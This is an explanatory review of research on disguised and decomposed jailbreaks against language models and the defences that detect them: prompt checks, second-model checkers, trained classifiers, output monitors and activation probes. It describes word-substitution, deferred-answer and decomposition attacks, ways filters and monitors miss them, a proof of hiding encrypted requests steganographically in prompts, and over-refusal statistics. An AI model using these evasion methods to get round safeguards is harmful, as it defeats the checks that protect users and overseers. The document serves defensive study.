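# Detecting harmful intent in disguised or decomposed requests to language models

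## What are disguised and decomposed requests, and where can a defence act?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies use these models to build chat services that answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out tasks with software tools. Providers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks use strings of gibberish or invented personas. Others hide the user's goal by replacing revealing words with innocent ones, putting a harmless task before the harmful one, or splitting the goal into pieces that each look ordinary.

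### How a chat model answers, and how it refuses

A chat model receives one sequence of text, made up of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes many layers of numbers, called activations, for each token. It uses the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. Many current models also produce working text, which is reasoning written before the answer.

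Refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this as teaching a binary rule, under which the model should comply if the prompt is safe and decline if it is unsafe. The OpenAI researchers show that this approach fails easily. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two phrasings. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

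OpenAI's replacement, used in GPT-5, scores the answer. The reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1, so an answer that clearly breaks the policy scores zero however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same. The score still covers only one prompt and its final answer, so it largely misses a goal spread over many prompts.

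Another weakness is that safety training changes a model's predictions almost only over the first few tokens of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending multi-turn conversations, starts from this finding. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once an answer begins with an apology, the base model would continue the apology even without safety training. If the model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions, which governs how far a training step can move them, stays below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Training on later tokens therefore barely changes the model, and most of the learning happens on the first few.

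The proof assumes near-certainty about the next token, but in two Llama models its probability rose steeply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers count this as support for a weaker version of the claim. The practical effect is still large. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started the model's answer with 25 tokens of harmful text and let it continue. Refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

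Providers can add a monitor, which is any system, separate from the model or part of it, that reads the interaction and can flag or stop it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak of a monitored model as successful only if the model produces harmful content and the monitor lets the interaction pass. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what it reads, when it runs and how it scores what it finds. The disguises below mostly exploit limits in what the monitor reads and when it runs.

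### Three disguises and one novel

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel. The chatbot has the full text and an instruction not to reveal the ending, which is that the harbourmaster killed the shipowner. If a reader asks outright who did it, the chatbot refuses to answer. The ending stands in for harmful information, and a determined reader has several other ways to get it.

**Word substitution** replaces revealing words with innocent ones, riddles or codes that the model can still interpret. The reader proposes a game in which every character is a vegetable and the harbourmaster is the leek, and then asks which vegetable spoiled the soup. The chatbot replies, "The leek." A check that scans the question for words about murder would miss this, as would a check that scans only the answer, because the meaning depends on the key that matches characters to vegetables. *Constitutional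 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers did this to an earlier Anthropic system that checked input and output separately. They had the model write about sensitive substances under harmless names, so that parts of the output made no sense without the prompt.

**A deferred answer** comes late because the model first does a harmless-looking task. The reader asks for a long study guide that opens with the history of the harbour, then covers the main characters, then summarises every chapter in order. The request does not explicitly ask for the ending, but when the chatbot reaches the last chapter it is already summarising and is most likely to continue. The work on shallow refusal suggests why this could succeed, since the model is by then well past the point at which training most strongly favours a refusal. This is an inference, because Lyu and Zhang and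 their colleagues placed text directly in the model's output and did not test long harmless tasks.

**A decomposition attack** splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. For example, a reader trying to get a chatbot to give away the culprit in a mystery novel might ask who had a key to the boathouse, and later which characters were at the dance at midnight and which of them is left-handed. Any member of a book club might ask these questions, but only one character fits all the answers, so the reader can identify the culprit without the chatbot naming them. Pramod and colleagues formally define the attack as a set of sub-requests q₁ to qₖ that together accomplish a harmful intent h, while no single qᵢ does. A check that looks at one message at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss the attack.

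Writing such pieces takes some care, because harm often lies in a combination. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, splits each task so that no subtask contains both a capability, such as sending a message, and the concrete values that make its use harmful. The tasks have three to nine subtasks each, with an average of six. The paper checked whether the subtasks looked harmless by showing each one to three guard models without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks.

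Attackers also mix these methods. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that scatter fragments of a question through a long, harmless document and have the model reassemble them, sometimes replying in code as well. However, disguise makes the answers attackers get less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this type. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

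### The points where a defence can act

A defence can act at several points, from when a request arrives to when the user stops using the service. Checking later generally provides more evidence but also means the user has already received more of the model's output.

| Point | What the check can use | What the user already has | In the novel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The wording of the request | Nothing | A question about vegetables, or a request for a study guide |
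| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt or writes | Nothing at the end of the prompt; later, any text already sent | Possibly a trace of "murderer" behind the word "leek" |
| Working text | The model's reasoning before it answers | Nothing, if the provider withholds this text | A note that the leek is the harbourmaster |
| The answer as it streams | The answer so far, ideally with the prompt | Everything sent before the flag | The study guide up to the last chapter |
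| The conversation | Earlier requests and answers | All earlier answers | The key, the dance and the left hand, side by side |
| Across sessions | Records of several conversations or accounts, if the provider can link them | All answers from earlier sessions | One question from each of three visits |

A check on the prompt is the only one in the table that always happens before the model starts to answer. It can reject a request before the provider pays for an answer, and it works even for a defender with no access to the model's internals, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on guarding encrypted model use, points out. However, it has the least information to work with. Reading the model's activations gives a second view of the same request, but with a closed commercial model, usually only the provider can do this. The signal may also be weak until the answer is under way. Zhang and colleagues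 found that the model's internal states for harmful and benign conversations overlapped right after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer grew longer, provided the states were read at specially inserted tokens.

A model's working text can reveal a plan before the user sees any of it, but only if the model writes the plan down. In the o3 case, the model responded to the suspicious phrasing by writing that policy ruled out the request. The published excerpt for the neutral phrasing shows the model planning the calculation.

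An output check can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked benign. A check that waits for the complete text either delays the reply or comes too late. Zhang and colleagues warn that when external guards are slow, harmful content may already have reached the user. Checking the text in small batches as the model writes it reduces how much harmful content gets through. An exchange classifier, a monitor that judges the output together with the prompt that produced it, can also connect details in the output to details in the prompt.

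A monitor cannot detect a well-made decomposition from a single exchange. It has to be stateful, meaning that it keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge each new one. The record must also cover a wide enough scope, which *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) describes as ranging from a turn to a session to several linked sessions.

Such a monitor can also flag too early. A flag on the boathouse question would penalise an ordinary reader. Pramod and colleagues give credit only when the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that carries out the goal. When the model acts through tools, a late flag may be worth little, since nobody can recall data that has already been sent. With text the loss is more gradual, because a reader who has two of the three clues may still lack the answer.

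### What the usual figures measure

Most monitors produce a score, and their operators must choose the threshold above which to flag a request or conversation. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent requests or conversations that a monitor flags, and small differences in it matter because misuse is rare. If 100 of a million conversations are malicious, a false-positive rate of 10% produces about 100,000 false flags and at most 100 correct ones. Reducing the rate to 0.05% would cut the false flags to about 500.

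Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors to flag up to 10% of benign transcripts. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the live figure includes any genuine attacks and counts queries instead of whole transcripts. Even so, a monitor with a good catch rate at the 10% limit may not have one at a flag rate that a provider could accept.

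Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered, and it can happen without a monitor. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, without any added defence, it refused 14% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound alarming. Counting only refusals may understate the problem. *TERM* (2026), a paper on another jailbreak defence, separates full refusals from milder over-caution, such as warnings that do not fit the question.

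The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful help sought. It is probably the least dependable of these numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count each goal as one attempt, which may include hundreds of tries and succeeds if any one of them works. In their example, Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack could use 392 responses per goal and the older one only a single response. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, this is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392.

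*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. The study ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, and judged the responses in three ways. One judge checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model with written instructions to check whether the answer was specific and convincing. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. Part of the reason is that some responses only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. This was true of 31 of 50 responses selected from one model.

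No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack based on nested fiction had a success rate of 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model.

The number of tries also mattered. On one model, an attack that keeps rewording the request had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the fictional attack, when it could collect up to 25 responses and the fictional attack only one. When both could collect at most five, the rates were 16% and 66%. The rewording attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the response limit does not explain the whole reversal. The researchers then sent Llama 2 the 50 requests undisguised. With one response per request, no judge found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rates were 100%, 80% and 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

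The models in this study are small and mostly old, the researchers did not repeat the full experiment, and nobody had validated the language-model judge for this use, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The problem they reveal is general, though. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, so it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Two papers could therefore report a gap of that size even if their defences worked equally well. Comparisons within one study are more reliable when they use the same requests, judge and number of tries.

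Decomposition adds another difficulty because each answer may be harmless on its own. A judge that reads the chatbot's replies about the key, the dance and the left-handed guest one at a time would record three failed attacks, even though someone who has read all three knows who killed the shipowner.

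## Can harmful intent be recognised from the prompt alone?

A prompt check must find the user's goal in the request itself, and disguises differ in how much of the goal they reveal. The vegetable game includes the key to its own code, so a checker that reads the whole message can use it. The request for a study guide only implies that the ending will come, and the boathouse question gives no sign of the goal. Researchers have mostly built prompt checks for disguises like the vegetable game, and have tested them on single messages.

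### Asking the model what the user wants

One early approach has the model interpret a request before answering it. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs no extra training and calls the same model twice. In the first call, an instruction placed before the user's message tells the model to state the message's essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer yet. In the second call, the model receives that whole exchange and an instruction to answer the original message within its safety rules. For the vegetable question, the first call should produce something like "the user wants to know who the murderer is", and the second a refusal.

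The researchers tested intention analysis on eight models, from small open ones to GPT-3.5, with up to five collections of jailbreaks. On the five models with the weakest protection, it reduced the average attack success rate from 72.7% to 3.79%. One collection is a fair test of disguise because it splits up the harmful text and wraps it in code-like instructions. Its success rate fell from 73.4% to 0.31% on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, but only from 89.6% to 19.2% on the larger MPT-30B. Intention analysis also made attacks written in ciphers and less common languages less successful on GPT-3.5. The researchers left the smaller models out of the cipher test because they may not be able to follow a cipher.

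The extra call raised the average time per request from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds on Vicuna-7B and from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds on GPT-3.5. A version that puts both steps into one call adds no time, but on the weakest model attacks still succeeded 39.0% of the time, against 6.12% with two calls. The defence also sometimes made ordinary answers worse. In a comparison against a fixed reference model, a judge preferred Llama 3 8B's answers 78.8% of the time without the defence and 69.6% with it, although Vicuna-13B's score rose slightly.

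Intention analysis may not work by recognising intent. When the researchers replaced the model's statement of intent with a blank label or random tokens, the success rate on a set of role-play jailbreaks stayed below 10%, even when every statement was wrong. They attribute this to the format of the two-step exchange. The reminder in the second step probably isn't the whole explanation, because on Vicuna-7B a plain safety reminder left an average success rate of 48.0%, compared with 2.85% for intention analysis.

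Two of the measurements should also be treated with caution. The paper reports that several models recognised the intention nearly 100% of the time, but it counted a success whenever the reply opened with the words the instruction had asked for. For most of the attacks, it counted an answer as a refusal if the answer contained any phrase from a fixed list, which includes "illegal" and "unethical". A model that has just discussed the legality of a request may well use those words while helping, which would make the defence look better than it is.

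Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reactivating Alignment* that defences which add safety instructions to the model's context remain vulnerable to prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions. Intention analysis shares this weakness because the model receives the instruction to analyse together with the text it must analyse.

### Checking with a second model

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) moved the check to a separate copy of the model or to a different model. The system sends each prompt to the main model and the checker at the same time. The main model starts to answer as usual, but the system holds the answer back until the checker replies. The checker receives the prompt inside one of two detection instructions. The "direct" instruction is to quote any part of the text that breaks the safety rules. The "intent" instruction is to summarise the true intent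 in one sentence and then judge that summary. If the checker replies "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that quotes the offending part.

Running the two models at the same time removes most of the delay, since the checker's output for an ordinary request can be a single word. In three of the four set-ups with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no added delay, and in the fourth about 80% had none. Jailbreak prompts were delayed more, by an average of up to 1.56 seconds for one type of attack on GPT-4.

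The experiments also showed that a model can often detect an attack that it would have answered. For the median type of attack, GPT-4 with the direct instruction missed about one eighth as many attacks as it answered when asked normally, and GPT-3.5 with the intent instruction missed a little under half as many as it answered when asked normally.

Indirect jailbreaks are the hardest part of the test. DrAttack splits a request into fragments and replaces some words with harmless ones, while Puzzler supplies clues that let the model infer the request. The table shows how often each attack got past the whole system, including the main model's own refusals. The "trained checker" is Llama 2 7B, a small open model that the researchers trained on GPT-4's verdicts, using prompts from a set of about 39,000.

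| Main model | Checker | Instruction | DrAttack | Puzzler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 78% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Direct | 78% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Intent | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained checker | Direct | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained checker | Intent | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | None | – | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Direct | 4% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Intent | 13% | 28% |
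| GPT-4 | Trained checker | Direct | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | Trained checker | Intent | 17% | 14% |

As a checker, GPT-3.5 barely helps against DrAttack, whereas GPT-4 stops most of it, so the checker's ability matters. Training can also give a small model this ability. With the intent instruction, the small trained checker did far better than GPT-3.5 on DrAttack and almost as well as GPT-4. It did worse with the direct instruction, probably because a prompt made of harmless fragments has no harmful passage to quote.

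The trained checker learned only from English examples. It missed 58% of harmful Bengali requests aimed at GPT-3.5 when given the intent instruction and 75% when given the direct one. In that case, most of the remaining protection came from GPT-3.5's own refusals.

Both checks slightly reduced the share of ordinary requests GPT-4 answered in this test. Of 805 general instructions, it answered 97.3% without the defence, 94.6% with the direct check and 97.0% with the intent check. As in the intention-analysis study, most of the attack success rates are the share of responses that contained no refusal phrases.

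### DoubtProbe: looking for what a summary loses

Both of these methods depend on a model correctly interpreting a prompt written to be misinterpreted. In *DOUBTPROBE*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find a signal that doesn't require this. They observed that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but rearrange the information needed to express it, so a structured summary of the prompt may lose some of that information. The loss can then count as evidence of a jailbreak.

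Suppose a reader scatters the letters of "who killed the shipowner" through a long list, with instructions for putting them back together and answering the result. DoubtProbe's structural branch would handle this in three steps:

- One call to a language model converts the prompt into a form with fixed fields, including the type of task, a summary of the goal, a preview of each block of text, code or data, and a note of any steps for decoding or assembling content. The call makes no judgement about safety.
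- Another call rewrites the request using only this form. It might produce "assemble a list of letters into a sentence and respond to it".
- A final call compares the rewritten request with the original and blocks it if important content, constraints or assembly steps have gone missing. Here the letters have disappeared, so the system refuses, even though no step has worked out what the letters spell.

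The researchers support this with a short proof. Let f(Q) be the form extracted from a request Q. If f(Q₁) = f(Q₂) but the two requests differ in some important property, then no procedure that uses only the form is guaranteed to restore that property for both. The proof is correct, but it applies to harmless requests as much as to harmful ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether disguised prompts lose more in the summary than ordinary prompts do.

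In DoubtProbe's separate semantic audit, a model judges whether the original request seeks practical help with something harmful. Under the published instructions, the model must also block a request if the rewritten version has toned down a harmful goal. DoubtProbe refuses the request if either this audit or the other branch blocks it.

Yin and colleagues ran both the defence and the main model on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They used about 3,700 attack prompts: 100 undisguised harmful requests, several sets of optimised or rewritten jailbreaks, 390 role-play prompts known as DAN, and 2,600 prompts from CodeAttack, most of which hide requests in code-like structures. GPT-4o judged whether each final response gave harmful help, and agreed with the majority of three human experts on 98.3% of a sample. The next table gives the results for the hardest sets, including those for each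 branch alone. PAIR consists of fluent prompts that another model rewrote repeatedly until they worked, and "Python stack" is the CodeAttack category that succeeded most often without a defence.

| Test | No defence | Structural branch only | Semantic audit only | Full DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python stack, attack success | 96.9% | 0.2% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| PAIR, attack success | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
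| DAN, attack success | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Average over nine attack sets | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The structural comparison almost eliminates attacks that depend on assembling pieces of code, but it barely affects DAN, whose prompt is coherent prose and survives summarising. The semantic audit works better on average. In the same tests, the Python-stack attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time against SelfDefend's intent check, which suggests that the structural comparison adds useful protection.

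The paper's abstract reports that the success rate on "JBB" (JailbreakBench) fell from 29.3% to 10.0%, but the published results reproduce the 29.3% only if they include the DAN prompts, which come from a different collection. Without those prompts, the remaining success rate is below 1%, so nearly all of the failures are DAN prompts. The overall figure of 15.2% for CodeAttack without a defence is also hard to reconcile with its five categories, which average about 24% if each has 520 prompts as stated. The category results are probably a better guide.

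The refusal rate was 2.2% on 805 general instructions and 1.6% on 775 harmless questions that sound suspicious. Some other defences stopped more attacks but refused more benign requests than any provider would accept. SmoothLLM, which alters several copies of the prompt and combines the results, let only 0.4% of attacks through on average but refused 96.4% of the benign requests.

Neither benign set tests the structural branch much, though. In one published example, DoubtProbe blocked an attack because the rewritten request described three blocks of code in general terms and lost their contents. A programmer's harmless request for help with a long file could lose just as much, because the form keeps only a preview of each block. The same might happen when someone pastes in a chapter and asks for a correction. The paper doesn't include a set of benign requests with long code or documents,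 which would test this directly, so the 1.9% figure is good evidence only for fairly ordinary short requests.

Attackers who could adjust their prompts in response to DoubtProbe succeeded more often than fixed prompts did. Three automated methods succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. In one documented failure, the rewriting step preserved a request for details of illegal evasion framed as fiction, and the semantic audit allowed it. When the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 70B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 4.4%, but refusals of benign requests rose to 4.6%. Responses reportedly take only 5% longer than with the undefended model, because the checks run while the main model writes. That estimate comes from five ordinary and five harmful prompts, each timed three times.

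### Training a classifier from a written policy

The defences discussed so far rely mainly on instructions to general-purpose models. Anthropic instead trained dedicated classifiers for its earlier system, the one shown above to be vulnerable to harmless code names. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned a written policy into training data.

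The policy, called a constitution, lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The permitted list helps the classifier learn the boundary between the two and reduces refusals of legitimate questions.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software produces many variants of each example by translating or paraphrasing it, changing the surrounding instructions, or applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another model generates new jailbreaks from descriptions of existing ones, including long prompts and attacks spread over several turns. The developers add harmless material from contractors to limit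 false positives. If the policy changes, they can generate new data and retrain.

The prompt classifier is a language model fine-tuned on this data. It reads the entire input inside a template describing the task and predicts a verdict as its next token. The developers also trained it to block attempts to set up coded communication or to make the output impossible to understand without the input. In a domain covered by the policy, it could therefore reject the vegetable game for setting up a code, even if the question about the soup looked harmless.

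The researchers tested two classifiers, one that read the prompt and one that read the output. To measure what each contributed, they used a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack the system. With ordinary safety training alone, about 14% of these prompts obtained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The prompts alone therefore gave a trained classifier enough evidence to stop roughly six in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

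This result comes from a narrow domain and a strict system that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 14% starting point is low partly because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. One of the two most successful strategies was paraphrasing a harmful question to sound benign. In later experiments with classifiers of five sizes, larger classifiers were more robust, and larger prompt classifiers lost less accuracy on attacks unlike their training data. That fits the SelfDefend results, where better checkers recognised more disguises.

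### A mathematical limit on prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no amount of training can close the remaining gap when the filter has much less computing time than the model it protects.

Their set-up consists of a language model that produces harmful output for at least some prompts, a simple program G that stands in for ordinary users by writing highly varied innocent prompts, and a prompt filter. The filter must let nearly all of G's prompts through, since otherwise it could reject everything. Its developers may query the model while training it, but in use the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and runs significantly faster than the model.

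Under these conditions, for any such G, there is an adversarial program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ with the following property. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, and no filter significantly faster than M′ can distinguish them from prompts written by G. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

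The construction first hides a message in ordinary wording. Suppose half of all readers would ask who "had" a key to the boathouse and half would ask who "held" one. A writer can use that choice to send one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the two wordings will still appear equally often across many readers. A language model makes such a choice at every token. G′ writes prompts as G would, but uses a chosen string of bits in place of random numbers. Anyone who knows G can work backwards from the prompt to the string. As long as the string looks random, the prompts look like ordinary ones. Most choices in real text aren't evenly balanced, so the procedure carries unused randomness from one token to the next to avoid losing any of the message.

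G′ then has to make a harmful request m look random. It creates a puzzle x with solution g(x), encrypts m using the solution as the key, and hides the string

R = (x, Enc(g(x), m))

in the prompt. M′ recovers R, solves the puzzle, decrypts m and answers it. If the decryption fails, M′ treats the prompt as an ordinary one and answers it normally.

The puzzle is to compute r^(2ᵗ) mod n, the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The only known way to do this without the primes is to start with r and square it t times in sequence, taking the remainder each time. Anyone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent first. With n = 35, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver without the primes squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 16 and get the same answer in four squarings. With realistic numbers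 the difference is far larger. G′ chooses the primes itself, so it can create the puzzle quickly.

G′ sets t so that M′ has enough computing time to finish the squarings but the filter does not. The filter therefore cannot distinguish the encrypted request from random bits, or the prompt from an innocent one. A filter with as much time as M′ could solve the puzzle and read the request. In the full proof, the puzzle itself must also look like random bits, which takes additional cryptography.

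Ball and colleagues extend the result in two ways. First, if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker can use, the filter fails even when it has more computing time than the model, as long as it doesn't have enough to break the encryption. This requires a model built to cooperate with attackers. Second, a filter that rewrites each prompt to destroy hidden messages still fails if the message is in a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, that survives the edits the filter can make.

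### What the theorem means for real filters

The proof establishes that some models have undetectable harmful prompts, but not that any commercial model does. M′ searches each prompt for a hidden string and solves puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that experts had seen as a theoretical edge case.

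This is a reasonable warning against promising that a filter will stop everything, but it has little bearing on the disguises that people commonly use, which have to be simple enough for an existing model to understand. The evidence on those is more encouraging. The Anthropic prompt classifier stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and DoubtProbe stopped nearly all of the code puzzles. The small trained checker in SelfDefend caught most DrAttack prompts aimed at GPT-4, which is presumably a far larger model, so a filter weaker than the model it protects can recognise many disguises if its training suits the task.

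The gap could still matter more as models use more computation on each request. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning can decode a prompt step by step, which a classifier that reads the prompt once cannot do. The theorem proves a precise version of this for time-lock puzzles. None of the experiments above measured how far it holds for ordinary ciphers and riddles, so the size of the practical problem is unknown.

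One way to avoid the theorem's main result is to use a filter as capable as the model, as when GPT-4 checks prompts for GPT-4 or DoubtProbe runs on the same Qwen model that it protects. Ball and colleagues object that a provider with such a filter could simply use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that the filter was safe. The first objection seems hasty, because in the SelfDefend tests GPT-4 as a checker caught many prompts that it would have answered as a chatbot, so the separate check added protection. The second objection is stronger, since a checker capable enough to decode a disguised request may also be capable of following instructions hidden inside it. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that their trained checkers withstood such attacks. However, a large second model would also add considerably to the cost of every request.

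The other option is to check again once the model has started to answer. In the construction above, M′ decrypts the request and answers it openly, so an output filter could catch the answer if its harm were easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, uses a similar idea. It lets the model write a few tokens, finds the parts of the prompt that match them in meaning, and discards much of the rest as likely disguise. It then measures how strongly the remaining text activates the model's internal signal for refusal. On a standard set of attacks, this kept the attacks' success rate below 5% for Mistral 7B and close to 3% for Llama 3 8B.

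Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof depends on an unusual idea of harm, in which an output is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard that decides this. As a more realistic case of harm that is hard to judge, the researchers suggest a business plan whose damage becomes clear only after someone carries it out. Step-by-step instructions are different because a user must be able to read them, and a filter usually can too unless they are in code.

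Extra computing time would not help a prompt filter against decomposition, since the boathouse question is the same whoever sends it.

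## Does the model register the harm even when it complies?

A prompt filter can use only the prompt's text. Whoever runs the model can also read its activations, the numbers it computes from that text, and several research groups have found traces of harm in the activations for prompts that the model went on to answer. If these traces mean that the model recognises the harm, a defence could use them to trigger a refusal. If they don't, or if the disguise removes them, the defence needs another way to detect the harm.

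### Directions for harm and refusal

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP update comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to lie in one part of this space and harmless prompts in another, the line from the harmless group to the harmful group gives a direction for harm.

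Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, use the standard estimate of such a direction, which subtracts one average from another:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average activation over harmful prompts and μ₋ is the average over harmless ones, taken at the same layer and token position. The division gives v a length of 1. A new prompt with activation h has the score h · v, which measures how far h lies along v.

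The direction researchers find depends on the token at which they average the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the averages at the markers that chat software inserts between the user's message and the answer. They found a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models. Removing it from the activations stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took the averages at the last token of the user's message and showed that harmfulness has its own direction. Other researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction also measured harmfulness.

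In an imaginary model that represents each token with two numbers, harmful prompts average (5, 6) at the end of the message and harmless prompts average (2, 2). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives a harm direction of (0.6, 0.8). At the marker after the message, the averages are (7, 1) and (3, 4), which gives a refusal direction of (0.8, −0.6). Projected onto these directions, an average harmful prompt scores 7.8 for harm and 5.0 for refusal, while an average harmless prompt scores 2.8 and 0. A disguised request might produce (6, 5) at the end of the message and (3, 3) at the marker. Its harm score would be 7.6, almost as high as for an openly harmful request, but its refusal score would be only 0.6, so the model would probably answer.

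The two directions in this example are at right angles, so moving a point along one doesn't change its score on the other. Real models come close to this only at some layers. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles by layer 27.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's behavior. Pushing the activations along the harm direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal assessment of harmfulness. In a post about the study, they report that a model may internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it, which is one way over-refusal could arise.

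### Attacks that leave the harm readable

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues looked for the same split in jailbreaks. They studied seven open Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then put harmful prompts inside role-play and similar framings. This reduced refusals by 41%, but the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%.

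The researchers call this a recognition–enforcement gap. They propose that the middle layers still carry a signal of harm, but the later layers, which prepare the next token, override it. Measurements on Qwen2.5 7B fit this explanation. Through the early and middle layers, the activations for a wrapped prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 with those for the original prompt, which the model refused. After layer 25, the similarity dropped below 0.6.

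Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced the signals for harm and refusal to different parts of the network. They compared 18 open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. For each attention and MLP update within the network, they measured how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts, and how far the update shifted the model's predictions from compliant words towards words of refusal. Probes separated the prompts best using attention updates, especially in early layers. They could already do so before chat training, and the training did not systematically improve the separation.

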